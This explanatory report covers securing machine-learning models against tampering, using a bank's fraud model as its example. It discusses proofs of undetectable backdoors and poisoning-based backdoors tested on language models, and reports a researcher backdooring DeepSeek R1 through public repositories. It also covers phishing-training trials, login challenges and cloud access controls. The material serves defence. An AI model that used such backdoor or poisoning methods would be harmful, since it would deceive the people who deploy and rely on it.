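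Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing a finished model may not reveal tampering. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank can measure the model's accuracy as often as it likes without learning that the key exists.

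Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with honest training. The honest procedure returns a model *h*, and the attacker's procedure returns a model *h̃* together with a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *h̃* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove two main results about such backdoors:

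- If one-way functions exist, every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only run the model and see its answers. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist.
- If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, a method called random Fourier features has a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights and the training data.

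In both results the attacker controls the training. With random Fourier features, the attacker needs to control only the random numbers, so the firm could run the agreed code on the agreed data and still plant the backdoor. Random Fourier features are much simpler than most current training, because the method draws one layer of weights at random and learns only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the same for large language models.

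The result about one-way functions covers far more models, including the bank's fraud-detection model. It is weaker, though, because someone who examined the model's structure might notice the added mechanism. Even a person who has seen inputs that activate the backdoor can't produce new ones, so the bank could not work out from past frauds which payments would get through next.

"Undetectable" here means only that tests cannot tell the altered model from an unaltered one before someone uses the backdoor. The bank would see the losses once fraudsters used it. Comparing the live file with a trusted copy would also reveal the replacement, because the comparison does not require understanding what the altered model does.

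A backdoor is harder to hide when it is planted through poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection if its hidden rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on a certain number of labelled examples can install the rule, a defender with as many examples can recover it by repeating the training. Making the rule too hard for the defender to learn would also prevent the attacker from installing it.

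Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy, the backdoored models followed it on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was hard, both the models and the reconstructions stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and a company may have none until someone has used the backdoor.

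### Poisoned data compared with replaced files

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data above the other ways of altering a model, mainly because they expect developers to notice direct changes to the weights. They recommend checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) and signed checkpoints to guard against swapped model files.

How well the ranking holds up depends on the access that the attacker has.

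| Experiment or proof | What the attacker must control | Needs an insider or a stolen account? |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Some of the public text that a company collects | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Some of the public text that a company collects | No |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | Usually |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning data | Usually |
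| Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning data | Usually |
| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Usually |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The training procedure or its random numbers | Yes, unless the attacker is the firm hired to train the model |

"Usually" allows for contractors who supply fine-tuning data and for companies that learn from users' feedback.

The ranking is right for outsiders, because anyone can publish text for a company to collect, whereas replacing a file requires access to the company's storage. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing text in public code repositories.

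The ranking is much less convincing for an intruder with a stolen account. The traces that Banerjee and Aarne describe, zeroed weights and a sudden rise in error, are signs of crude damage. A working model that the attacker trained elsewhere would show neither. The attacker could also test it before installing it, and would not need poisoned data to get past the company's filters and keep its effect through later training.

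A company can easily catch a swapped model file if it has a fingerprint of the approved file that the intruder cannot change. Without one, it would be relying on tests that backdoored models pass. A company without such fingerprints should therefore probably worry about replaced files before poisoned data, and adding fingerprints takes far less work than inspecting a whole dataset.

Altered training code is not ranked separately, although it may be harder to catch than either. At the bank, the real nightly job would produce the altered model, so a fingerprint taken when the job finished would match the file in service. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge the related difficulty that weights change constantly during training, leaving no fixed version to compare against. Reviewing the code before the job starts is therefore the best chance to stop this change.

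## Trials and field measurements of defences against account takeover

A company that can't be sure of detecting an altered model has good reason to stop intruders at login. Researchers have measured two defences on a large scale, training employees to recognise phishing and adding login checks that should block an attacker who has a stolen password. These studies counted clicks on links or break-ins to accounts. None measured tampering with models or singled out people who work on machine learning.

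Some of the evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign the defence at random, so the defence is the most likely cause of any later difference between the groups. The rest is telemetry, the records that a login or training platform collects in ordinary use. Telemetry covers far more people, but companies and employees choose their own defences, and those who choose strong ones probably differ in other ways too.

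### A trial of phishing training in a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial in 2023 of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Each employee received a simulated phishing email about once a month, and anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test.

The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page. It contained either written advice or an interactive exercise, and covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them. In the fifth group, the control, those who clicked saw only an error message.

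On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a statistically significant difference. The choice of email had a much larger effect. The share of recipients who were fooled ranged from 1.8% for the least successful email to 30.8% for the most successful. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

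Such a small improvement would barely hinder an attacker who needs only one account. Suppose each of the bank's twenty pipeline staff receives an email that fools 10% of people, a typical rate in the trial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If training cuts the rate to 8.3%, the chance is still 82%.

The effect was small partly because few people took in the training. Only those who clicked saw it, and more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds. Employees completed 24% of the sessions.

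People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who saw one and left. Completion was not randomised, though, and those who finished may have been more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who finished the written advice, and they take this as some evidence that the exercise itself helped.

The hospital also requires an annual security course. Employees who had taken it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue, which suggests that recent completion is a weak predictor of whether an employee will click. This comparison was not randomised either, and it had no group that never took the course, so it can't rule out a small lasting benefit.

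Earlier and later trials were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied voluntary training pages at a large company and found that 801 people with access to the training fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 without it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found a small improvement, but according to Ho and colleagues, the trained employees did no better than those who were only emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again.

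Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Before a phishing test, some employees had to take a video course with a quiz, others took the same course plus interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until afterwards. In the test, 10.5% of trained employees and 9.8% of untrained ones clicked, a difference well within chance. But the control group had only 462 people, so its click rate had a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's.

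Training seemed to work better against the hardest emails than the easiest, by nine to ten points. Part of that gap arose because trained employees seemed to click on easy emails more often than untrained employees did, so the gap overstates how much training helped with the hard ones.

The trial also measured whether employees reported emails before anyone clicked on them, which is more useful to a security team than individual clicks. For 9 of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. If the firm's mail system could remove a reported email from every inbox within minutes, one employee's report could protect the rest. Training did not significantly improve reporting, so the benefit would come mainly from acting faster on the reports that employees already make.

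All of these trials used email. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, more cloud intrusions began with phone calls than with emails. Training that fails to stop people clicking on links may work better or worse against a persuasive caller.

### Why training companies report larger gains

KnowBe4, which supplies the hospital's yearly course, rejects findings like these. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, KnowBe4's Roger Grimes calls such studies limited and argues that they never run training as the company recommends, with simulated emails at least once a month. The hospital, however, did send its emails about monthly. Grimes, who admits to a bias, adds that fewer than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have had a data breach while they were customers. But companies that pay for training may also spend more on other defences, which would lower their breach rate whether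 or not the training worked.

The company KnowBe4 (2026) analysed 42 million simulated phishing emails at 64,000 organisations and reports that the share of employees likely to fall for one drops from 33.2% before training to 4.2% after a year. It calls this a 79% reduction, although those two averages imply 87%. The analysis has no untrained comparison group, so some of the drop could come from easier emails, employees learning to recognise the simulations, or its customers quitting before the year ends.

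Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) tested mandatory training, which the 2021 study had left out, in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. Over 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group received simulated phishing emails throughout 2024, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But every company had the training, so there was no untrained company for comparison. The success rates of individual emails also ranged from 0% to 36%, so a different mix of emails could have changed the failure rate by more than the training did.

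Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70% of employees who failed once did not fail again. Most of them would probably have avoided a second failure without any training. In the study, 5.1% of recipients fell for the average email, so an ordinary employee who received five more emails had a 77% chance of falling for none of them (0.949⁵).

| Study | Comparison | Change in failure rate with training |
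|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Randomised control group | −1.7 points |
| Rozema and Davis | Randomised control group | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Tóth and colleagues | Same companies before and after | −4.3 points |
| KnowBe4 | Customers before and after | −29.0 points |

Training records can also make training look harmful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid et al., 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and therefore saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked.

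Some of this gap exists because certain people click more than others, whatever page they see afterwards. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and its training page together raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Some page designs largely removed the increase. The estimate depends on statistical adjustment, which is weaker than random assignment, but it shows how much of a raw comparison can come from differences in who receives the training.

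### AI-written phishing

Language models let an attacker write a personal message to every employee at little cost. In an early experiment, Heiding and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails produced entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails made with some human help. The groups averaged about 25 people, so one person's click moves a rate by about four points, and the experiment can't show whether AI or the experts did better. The gap between either of them and ordinary phishing is much harder to explain by chance.

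Newer studies have mostly asked people what they would do. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers judge emails written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at four levels of personal detail. The odds that a participant chose "open the link" rose by 28% with each level, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). The participants knew that every email was fake, so their answers are a poor guide to how many people would click at work. GPT-4o was also well behind the models attackers could use by 2026.

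Asking people instead of testing them avoids an ethical problem, since a realistic test means sending personalised deceptive emails to people at work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also avoided this problem by collecting ratings of how suspicious the emails seemed. Francia and colleagues say the closest test of how AI-written phishing works in practice is a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, which measured clicks among about 7,700 recipients.

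The hospital's older, mass-produced emails could fool 30% of recipients, so it is even less sensible to depend on employees to notice better-written ones. Better writing would not affect a login check that works even when the employee believes the message.

### Login checks against real attackers

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined over 350,000 attempts to take over Google accounts in 2018. When a login looks suspicious, Google issues a challenge, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The researchers calculated each challenge's prevention rate as

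1 − (challenges passed ÷ challenges issued),

so an attacker who gave up counts as stopped. They separated automated attempts by bots from attempts with phished passwords and from attacks aimed at particular people.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Stopped both attempts |
| Approval prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
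| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% (±3) | Too few cases |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |

The numbers in brackets are margins of error in percentage points, where they exceed one.

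Text-message codes stopped nearly all the phishing but only about three quarters of the targeted attacks. Prompts did better, and Doerfler and colleagues attribute this partly to prompts showing the device and location of whoever is logging in, whereas a text message contains only a code.

The perfect score for security keys is not conclusive, because its margin of error suggests that only about a dozen phishing attempts targeted people who used them. Keys that stopped just 80% of attempts would still stop all twelve about 7% of the time. The people who had keys were probably also more careful than average. The way keys work is a better argument for them than this result.

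Microsoft's estimate covers business accounts, which are closer to those of a training team. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) used Microsoft's login records from April to September 2022. Specialists had reviewed only some of the suspicious accounts, so the researchers estimated the total number of compromised accounts by dividing the number confirmed by the share of all compromises that the reviews had probably caught. For accounts with multi-factor authentication, 1,525 confirmed cases became an estimated 59,414.

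One paper found that 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor authentication were compromised, compared with 1.0071% of those without it, a 99.22% lower risk. It also reports that over 99.99% of the protected accounts stayed secure. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99% of the unprotected accounts also stayed secure, and most accounts in either group may never have faced a serious attack.

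A second sample better approximates attacks by someone who already has the password. It covered 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication that attackers tried to enter using a leaked password, and the second check kept them out of 98.56% of the accounts. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%. The paper gives no separate figure for security keys or passkeys.

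Neither company assigned the defence at random. An organisation that turns on multi-factor authentication may also have better mail filters and stricter rules about devices, which could explain some of the 99.22%. The difference is so large that multi-factor authentication almost certainly accounts for most of it. Both studies are also several years old, and criminals can now buy ready-made phishing pages that relay a code as the employee types it.

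Google's figures for targeted attacks are probably a better guide for the bank than Microsoft's 99%, because an attacker who wants to change a fraud-detection model has picked out a small group of people and can keep trying. In Google's data, the successful targeted attacks involved up to nine challenges.

### How a site-bound key defeats a fake login page

When an employee registers a security key or passkey with a site, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's address. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, and the browser adds the address of the page requesting the login. The device signs both with the private key. The site uses the public key to check that the signature covers the number it sent and its own address.

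An attacker's page can fetch a fresh number from the real site and pass it to the employee's browser. But the browser adds the address of the attacker's page, and the device has no key for that address, so it produces no signature for the attacker to relay. If the device did sign, the real site would reject the signature because it would contain the wrong address. The login therefore fails even when the employee believes the page is real.

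A six-digit code isn't tied to a particular site. Doerfler and colleagues point out that the app generating the code can't detect which page the employee is about to type it into. Ho and colleagues recommend hardware-based login and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Password managers give weaker protection than hardware-based login because an employee who trusts the fake page can copy the password across by hand.

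### Ways round a strong login

A security key protects only the login. It doesn't stop malware from copying session tokens, and these prevention rates don't measure that kind of theft. Device-code phishing also bypasses the key.

If a site accepts either a passkey or a text-message code, an attacker will choose the code, so the account is only as safe as the code makes it. Google's system limited this risk by issuing the strongest challenge the account's owner could be expected to pass, and an attacker who failed it could not switch to a weaker type. During account recovery, people without two-factor authentication could sometimes use weaker proofs of identity, but Google required several in a row and blocked attempts from high-risk devices and networks.

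Companies still offer weaker ways to sign in because strong checks also lock out legitimate users. Google (2019) describes an experiment in which 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time.

Employees who are locked out of their accounts usually call the company's help desk, so impostors do the same. None of these studies measured how often help desks are deceived, so a company could adopt security keys because of Google's figures and still not know whether an impostor could get in through its help desk. Giving each employee a second key in advance would make resets rarer, and the help desk would then have time to check each request more carefully.

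### Keys that programs use

Login checks for employees don't protect the access keys that many programs store in files or code. Leon's scan found nearly 3,000 public Google keys that worked on Gemini. Counting working keys is more informative than counting strings that merely look like keys, but the scan didn't measure how long the keys stayed valid or what share of all keys had leaked. The late-2025 intrusion used AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022, which suggests that a leaked key can keep working for about three years, though one case can't show whether that is typical.

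How long a credential works matters as much as how often one leaks. On average, the number of usable leaked credentials at any time is

leaks per month × months that each one stays valid.

If the bank leaks one access key a month and each works for three years, 36 working keys will be in circulation after three years. If it instead leaked one token a month and each lasted an hour, there would usually be no working tokens in circulation, and the average would be about 0.001.

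This is the main argument for short-lived workload credentials. A job that gets temporary tokens through its service account needs no permanent key that a developer could leave in the code. At the bank, a copy of last year's training code would then contain no key that still opened the model bucket.

The argument is strong for keys that sit unnoticed in old code, but weaker against thieves as fast as the AI agents in the six-hour theft. Attackers can then also target the platform's decision about which programs to trust, as they did in the 72-hour intrusion through a build pipeline.

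The evidence for short-lived credentials rests on how they work and on individual intrusions. Unlike the evidence on phishing training, it includes no randomised comparison. A company could run a useful one by moving a random half of its jobs to temporary tokens first, planting harmless decoy credentials, both temporary and long-lived, where real ones tend to leak, and recording how many still worked when someone tried them.

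## Access controls applied to a worked example

Login checks keep out many attackers but not all. At the bank, an attacker who takes over any one of the twenty employees' accounts can affect the next day's model. Seven access controls can reduce the number of accounts that give an attacker this ability to three and then to none. Nobody appears to have compared these controls in a trial, so the argument for them is based on how the cloud platforms enforce permissions and on some arithmetic.

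### Narrow roles

The bank's roles are already narrower than many ready-made ones. According to AWS, Amazon's web console automatically attaches the full-access policy when an administrator uses it to create a role for SageMaker jobs. AWS's example of a tighter policy covers only named buckets but lets a job read, write and delete files in all of them. If the bank used that policy for both its data bucket and its model bucket, a training job could rewrite the training table. The bank therefore needs one rule that lets the training account read the table and another that lets it write model files.

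AWS's *Persona reference*, the guide to a tool that proposes permissions for typical jobs, lists even broader permissions. Its set for people who run pipelines includes full access to S3. AWS has closed the tool to new customers, but existing ones can still use it.

Azure's built-in data scientist role allows everything in a workspace except changing the workspace itself and creating or deleting computing resources, according to Microsoft's *Manage access to Azure Machine Learning workspaces*. With that role, the bank's twelve data scientists could deploy models as well as train them. Microsoft's example of a tighter role blocks deployment to Azure's Kubernetes service but not to its managed endpoints, so a bank that served its model on a managed endpoint would have to add that restriction itself.

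Even the Reader role on Azure can reveal credentials for connected data stores. If the bank gave an auditor this role, a thief with the auditor's account might gain whatever write access those credentials allow. Customers can avoid this by connecting data stores without saved credentials, so that Azure checks the permissions of the employee or job requesting the data. By default, though, a workspace uses a shared key for its main storage account. Customers can switch the key off, but an administrator then has to give each user a storage role. Model packaging has known problems with the key off, and Microsoft does not support it.

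With narrow roles, an attacker who steals a data scientist's account cannot directly rewrite the training table or approve a model. The attacker can still edit the training code, because that is the data scientist's job. Narrow roles can also delay researchers, whose jobs fail if someone forgot to include a permission they need. On Azure, a role change can take between 15 minutes and an hour to apply. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* says that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than people need and recommends custom roles, but someone has to update them as the work changes.

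### Limits on attaching service accounts

Narrowing an employee's role achieves little if the employee can start a job under a powerful service account. An AWS administrator can limit which roles an employee may pass to a service and which services may receive them. In most cases, AWS advises against letting anyone pass every role. An administrator can approve all roles whose names start with a given prefix, but this also covers any role created later with that prefix. Approving roles by tag is not a safe substitute, since AWS warns that this method gives unreliable results.

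Google checks who may use a service account even when a program starts a job under its own identity. In *PipelineJob using a dedicated service account*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google refused such a request from a notebook's service account, and the suggested fix was to let the account act as itself. This strictness is reassuring, but a hurried engineer might respond to the error by granting the permission for every service account in the project.

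Google Cloud says it also limits customers to 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service. The bank could give each of its seventeen data scientists and data engineers a separate account and stay just under the limit. A team of more than 20 would have to share accounts or use several projects.

In Azure, by contrast, a training job normally reads data under the identity of the cluster it runs on if the data store has no saved credentials, according to Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services*. Microsoft lists the permission to submit jobs at the workspace level, so the simplest way to keep data scientists from using a production identity is to put the production machines in a separate workspace.

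A job on Azure can also run with the permissions of the employee who submits it, so the employee can't use the job to borrow other permissions. But every data scientist then needs standing access to the data, and the option doesn't work for jobs submitted through Azure's web interface. If the data store has saved credentials, the job uses those instead of the employee's permissions. The bank could use this option for experiments, but a nightly job shouldn't depend on one employee's account.

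The bank already limits its data scientists to the training account, so a thief who takes over a data scientist's account can't start a job as the deployment account and release a model. The thief can still run any code as the training account, and that code can overwrite approved model files. A researcher who needs a new data source has to wait for an administrator to extend a service account's permissions or approve another service account.

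### Separate accounts for experiments and production

Cloud customers can divide their resources between containers with separate permissions. Amazon confusingly calls such a container an account, while Google calls it a project. The bank could create one container for experiments, where data scientists start whatever jobs they like, and another for production, where only programs start jobs. The service account for experiments would have no write access in production.

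An AWS account is a fairly firm boundary because an employee can pass a role only to a service in the same account. A thief who controlled a data scientist's login in the experiments account could not attach the production training role to a job there. An administrator can let an identity in one account assume a role in another, but each such permission weakens the separation.

Google lets a job use a service account from another project if the customer allows the platform's service agent to create credentials for that account. The bank should not allow this for its production service accounts. A shared model registry on Azure could also weaken the separation, because Microsoft's role for registry users lets them write and delete models as well as read them.

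At the bank, separation would stop an attacker who had stolen a data scientist's account from using a training account to overwrite an approved model, but it would not stop them from editing the training code that the production job fetches from the repository after midnight.

Data scientists need realistic data for their experiments, but copying customers' payment data for them gives thieves another target. Read-only access to the production table avoids the copy but leaves a connection between the research and production environments. Data scientists also find it harder to investigate faults that appear only in production, because they can't log in there.

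The bank can retrain its model in production after a successful experiment, so no file has to cross the boundary. A company that spends months training a large language model can't practically repeat the training, so it has to move the finished file across, and the receiving side needs a reliable record of where the file came from.

### Reviewed code as the only way to start a production job

Under this control, the repository accepts a change to production code only after a second person has approved it. A build program then starts the production job from the approved code. Data scientists and data engineers lose their permission to start production jobs themselves.

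This rule would have stopped IBM's red team in the repository-token scenario, provided that the token could not override it. The rule has to cover everything that affects the model, including the preparation code, the settings, the schedule and the list of outside packages. TeamPCP's poisoned version of LiteLLM would have reached a company that always installed the newest release, even if nothing in its repository changed. The bank can avoid this by pinning each package to an exact version and treating an upgrade as a code change.

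When a job runs under the submitting employee's identity, Azure also validates a checksum of the submitted code. This protects the stored copy against tampering, but it doesn't help if the attacker changed the code before submission.

Review leaves three routes open. A reviewer may approve a harmful change without noticing what it does. An attacker may abuse the build program's own access to the cloud, as in the 72-hour intrusion. Customers can still influence the training table through their fraud reports.

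If the bank's staff made 25 changes a week and a reviewer spent half an hour on each, review would take 12.5 hours a week. That is a lot of time for a team of twenty, but review would take much longer without a separate place for experiments, because researchers would then need approval for every idea they wanted to try.

No data scientist or data engineer can now change the nightly model alone, but the three platform engineers can, because they control the permissions, the schedule and the review rule.

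### Storage that cannot be overwritten

All three cloud providers offer storage that protects a file for a set period, but this protection does not always stop someone from uploading another file under the same name. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that a lock protects one version of a file and still allows newer versions. If the bank's live service requested the model by name, it would load an attacker's newer version, even though the approved version remained unchanged in the same bucket.

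The bank could fix this by recording the exact version in the registry and having the live service fetch only that version. Alternatively, it could refuse uploads under names already in use, as AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes. It should also deny the training account permission to delete files, because an ordinary deletion hides a locked file even though the protected version survives.

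Whether Google and Microsoft refuse the upload depends on whether the customer keeps several versions of each file, as Google Cloud and Microsoft explain.

| Setting | Result of uploading a file under an approved model's name |
|---|---|
| Amazon Object Lock | The upload becomes the current version, and the approved one survives |
| Amazon conditional writes, enforced for the bucket | Amazon refuses the upload |
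| Google retention policy without versioning | Google refuses the upload |
| Google retention policy with versioning | The upload becomes the current version, and the approved one survives |
| Microsoft container-level protection without versioning | Microsoft refuses the upload |
| Microsoft version-level protection | The upload becomes the current version, and the approved one survives |

Some of these protections are easier to remove than others. Amazon's governance mode lets anyone with a special permission delete a protected version, and the web console uses that permission by default. In compliance mode, even the AWS account owner can't delete the version early without closing the account. Google and Microsoft let an administrator remove a retention policy until someone locks it, after which nobody can shorten it.

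Protected storage would stop a job from replacing an approved model, as long as the bank used a setting that rejects the upload or loaded models by exact version. An attacker could still submit a bad model under a new name. A lock would also preserve a poisoned training table, although the bank could return to earlier tables.

Training jobs often overwrite their own temporary files, so the bank should lock only released models and dated copies of the training table. Keeping 90 copies of 50 gigabytes each would take 4.5 terabytes. Personal data is a harder problem. The bank could not delete a customer's payments from a locked table before the retention period ended, so it would have to choose a period that its privacy obligations allow. Google advises against uploading a large file in parallel pieces to a protected bucket, because the pieces stay there until the retention period ends.

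### Temporary elevation

A platform engineer rarely needs to change permissions, but an attacker who takes over the account can change them at any time. With temporary elevation, the engineer has ordinary permissions most of the week and requests stronger ones for a particular task. The stronger permissions then expire automatically.

Suppose an engineer needs elevated permissions for two hours a week, and an attacker gets a one-hour session at a random time. The chance that the two overlap is about 2% ((2 + 1) ÷ 168), or closer to 8% if both always fall within a 40-hour working week. The control therefore works well against a short session, but badly against an intruder who keeps the account for weeks and waits, or who requests the elevation themselves. It stops such a request only if a second engineer has to approve it.

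Elevation doesn't help with the deployment service account, which needs its permissions every night. Researchers hardly notice elevation until something breaks at a weekend and the only engineer on duty can't find an approver. Companies usually keep an emergency account for this, which needs better protection than any other account. The bank could split the emergency account's credential between two people or lock it somewhere that two people must open together.

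### Two-person approval of releases

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise each new model before it goes into production, and that someone independently check that the deployed model matches the authorised one. The company should also record who authorised the model, what tests it passed and how it is supposed to behave. They want the same rule for changes to datasets and to the programs that filter training data.

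At the bank, two of the three platform engineers would have to approve each release, so a thief with one engineer's account could no longer put a different model live. The platform has to enforce this rule, and Azure's permissions make that awkward. For models managed with MLflow, one permission covers both adding a new version and moving a model to another stage, so anyone who can submit a candidate may also be able to mark it as ready. The bank would need a separate workspace, or a separate program that releases a model only after two engineers have approved it.

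Whoever controls the list of approvers can also defeat the rule. On Azure, a team leader can manage access by adding people to a group, without owning the workspace. An attacker with that leader's account could add a second stolen account to the approvers' group. Changes to the group therefore need two people as well. Requests from senior managers also need two people because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, executives often have authority to override security controls.

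Two approvers can still release a backdoored model, because its test scores look normal. It is more useful for them to check that the model came from reviewed code, the correct training table and the expected job. If each spent ten minutes on this every morning, the checks would take about 120 hours a year, and people who approve something every day soon stop looking closely. For a model that changes nightly, it is probably better for two people to approve the code and the rules for release, for a program to release models that meet those rules, and for two people to review every exception.

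Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their proposed measures slow work down so much that companies don't adopt them.

### The chance that an attacker gets enough accounts

Suppose each employee has a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing an account to an attacker, and takeovers are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of *n* employees loses an account in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that at least two of three do is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³.

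| Accounts the attacker needs | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Any one of 20 writers | 33% |
| Any one of 3 writers | 5.9% |
| Any two of 20 writers | 6.0% |
| One of 12 authors and one of 3 reviewers | 1.3% |
| Any two of 3 approvers | 0.12% |

Reducing the number of writers from twenty to three cuts the risk to less than a fifth of its original level. Keeping all twenty but requiring any two to agree has almost exactly the same effect. With three writers, requiring two to agree cuts the risk by another factor of about 50, so a second approval helps much more when only a few people can give it.

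Even 0.12% is slightly too high for the chance that an attacker controls both approvers' accounts at once, because it includes years in which the attacker takes over one account in March and the other in October. If the bank detects the first takeover and ends the session before the second, the attacker only ever controls one account at a time.

The table leaves out the possibility that an honest reviewer approves a harmful change. The chance that at least one of the twelve data scientists loses an account is 21.5%. If the attacker then submits a harmful change and the reviewer misses it one time in ten, the yearly chance of success is about 2.2%. That is higher than the 1.3% chance of stealing both an author's account and a reviewer's. Once only reviewers can approve changes, the bank may gain more from improving reviews than from protecting reviewers' accounts further.

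### When one failure exposes several accounts

In practice, takeovers are not independent. The attacks on ReliaQuest and Levi Strauss each targeted several employees. Employees of one company usually share a help desk and an identity provider, the service that handles their logins. An attacker who deceives the help desk once may be able to deceive it again to take over a second approver's account.

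Suppose half of each person's 2% risk comes from a shared failure. Each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker gains control of the help desk or identity provider and can enter any account. Each person also has a separate risk of about 1.01%, which keeps the individual total at 2%.

| Accounts the attacker needs | Independent takeovers | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 writers | 33% | 19% |
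| Any two of 3 approvers | 0.12% | 1.0% |

The chance of losing at least one account falls, because takeovers now tend to cluster in fewer years. But the chance of losing two of the three approvers rises nearly ninefold. Almost all of that risk now comes from the shared failure, so requiring a third approval would barely help.

Help-desk accounts may be an even larger risk. If any of ten help-desk workers can reset any employee's login, an attacker who takes over one worker's account can obtain both approvals. If each account has a 2% chance of being taken over, the chance that at least one of the ten is taken over is 18%, so the 0.12% figure would be far too low.

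The bank can reduce this risk with little effort because it has only three approvers. It could require two help-desk workers and an in-person meeting before anyone resets an approver's login. It could also suspend an approver's right to approve for a day after a reset, which would give the real owner time to notice. If the identity provider might fail, at least one approval should depend on a key that the provider can't replace.

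### What official guidance and companies' commitments cover

NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), published with foreign partner agencies on 22 May 2025, gives guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, summarises the three main risks it covers as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually come to differ from the data it learned from. The first two bear directly on tampering, and none of the three is theft. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the agencies addressed the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Its good-practice advice concerns data, so a company that follows it still has to protect its finished models.

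The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. The planned overlay closest to the bank's needs covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI, which includes models that score payments. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of it as a discussion draft in January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 February, to be considered for the initial public draft. Companies should check whether that draft has appeared before planning around the outline. NIST (2025) also describes work on guidance for AI developers that would connect SP 800-53 with NIST's practices for secure AI development.

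ETSI, a European standards body, has turned earlier technical guidance into a formal European standard, EN 304 223. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI systems throughout their life and covers tampering as well as theft, since it includes the poisoning of training data among the threats. It is meant for many kinds of organisation and does not prescribe details such as how many people must approve a release.

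*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, covers a narrower subject, the theft of weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers a company should be able to withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance.

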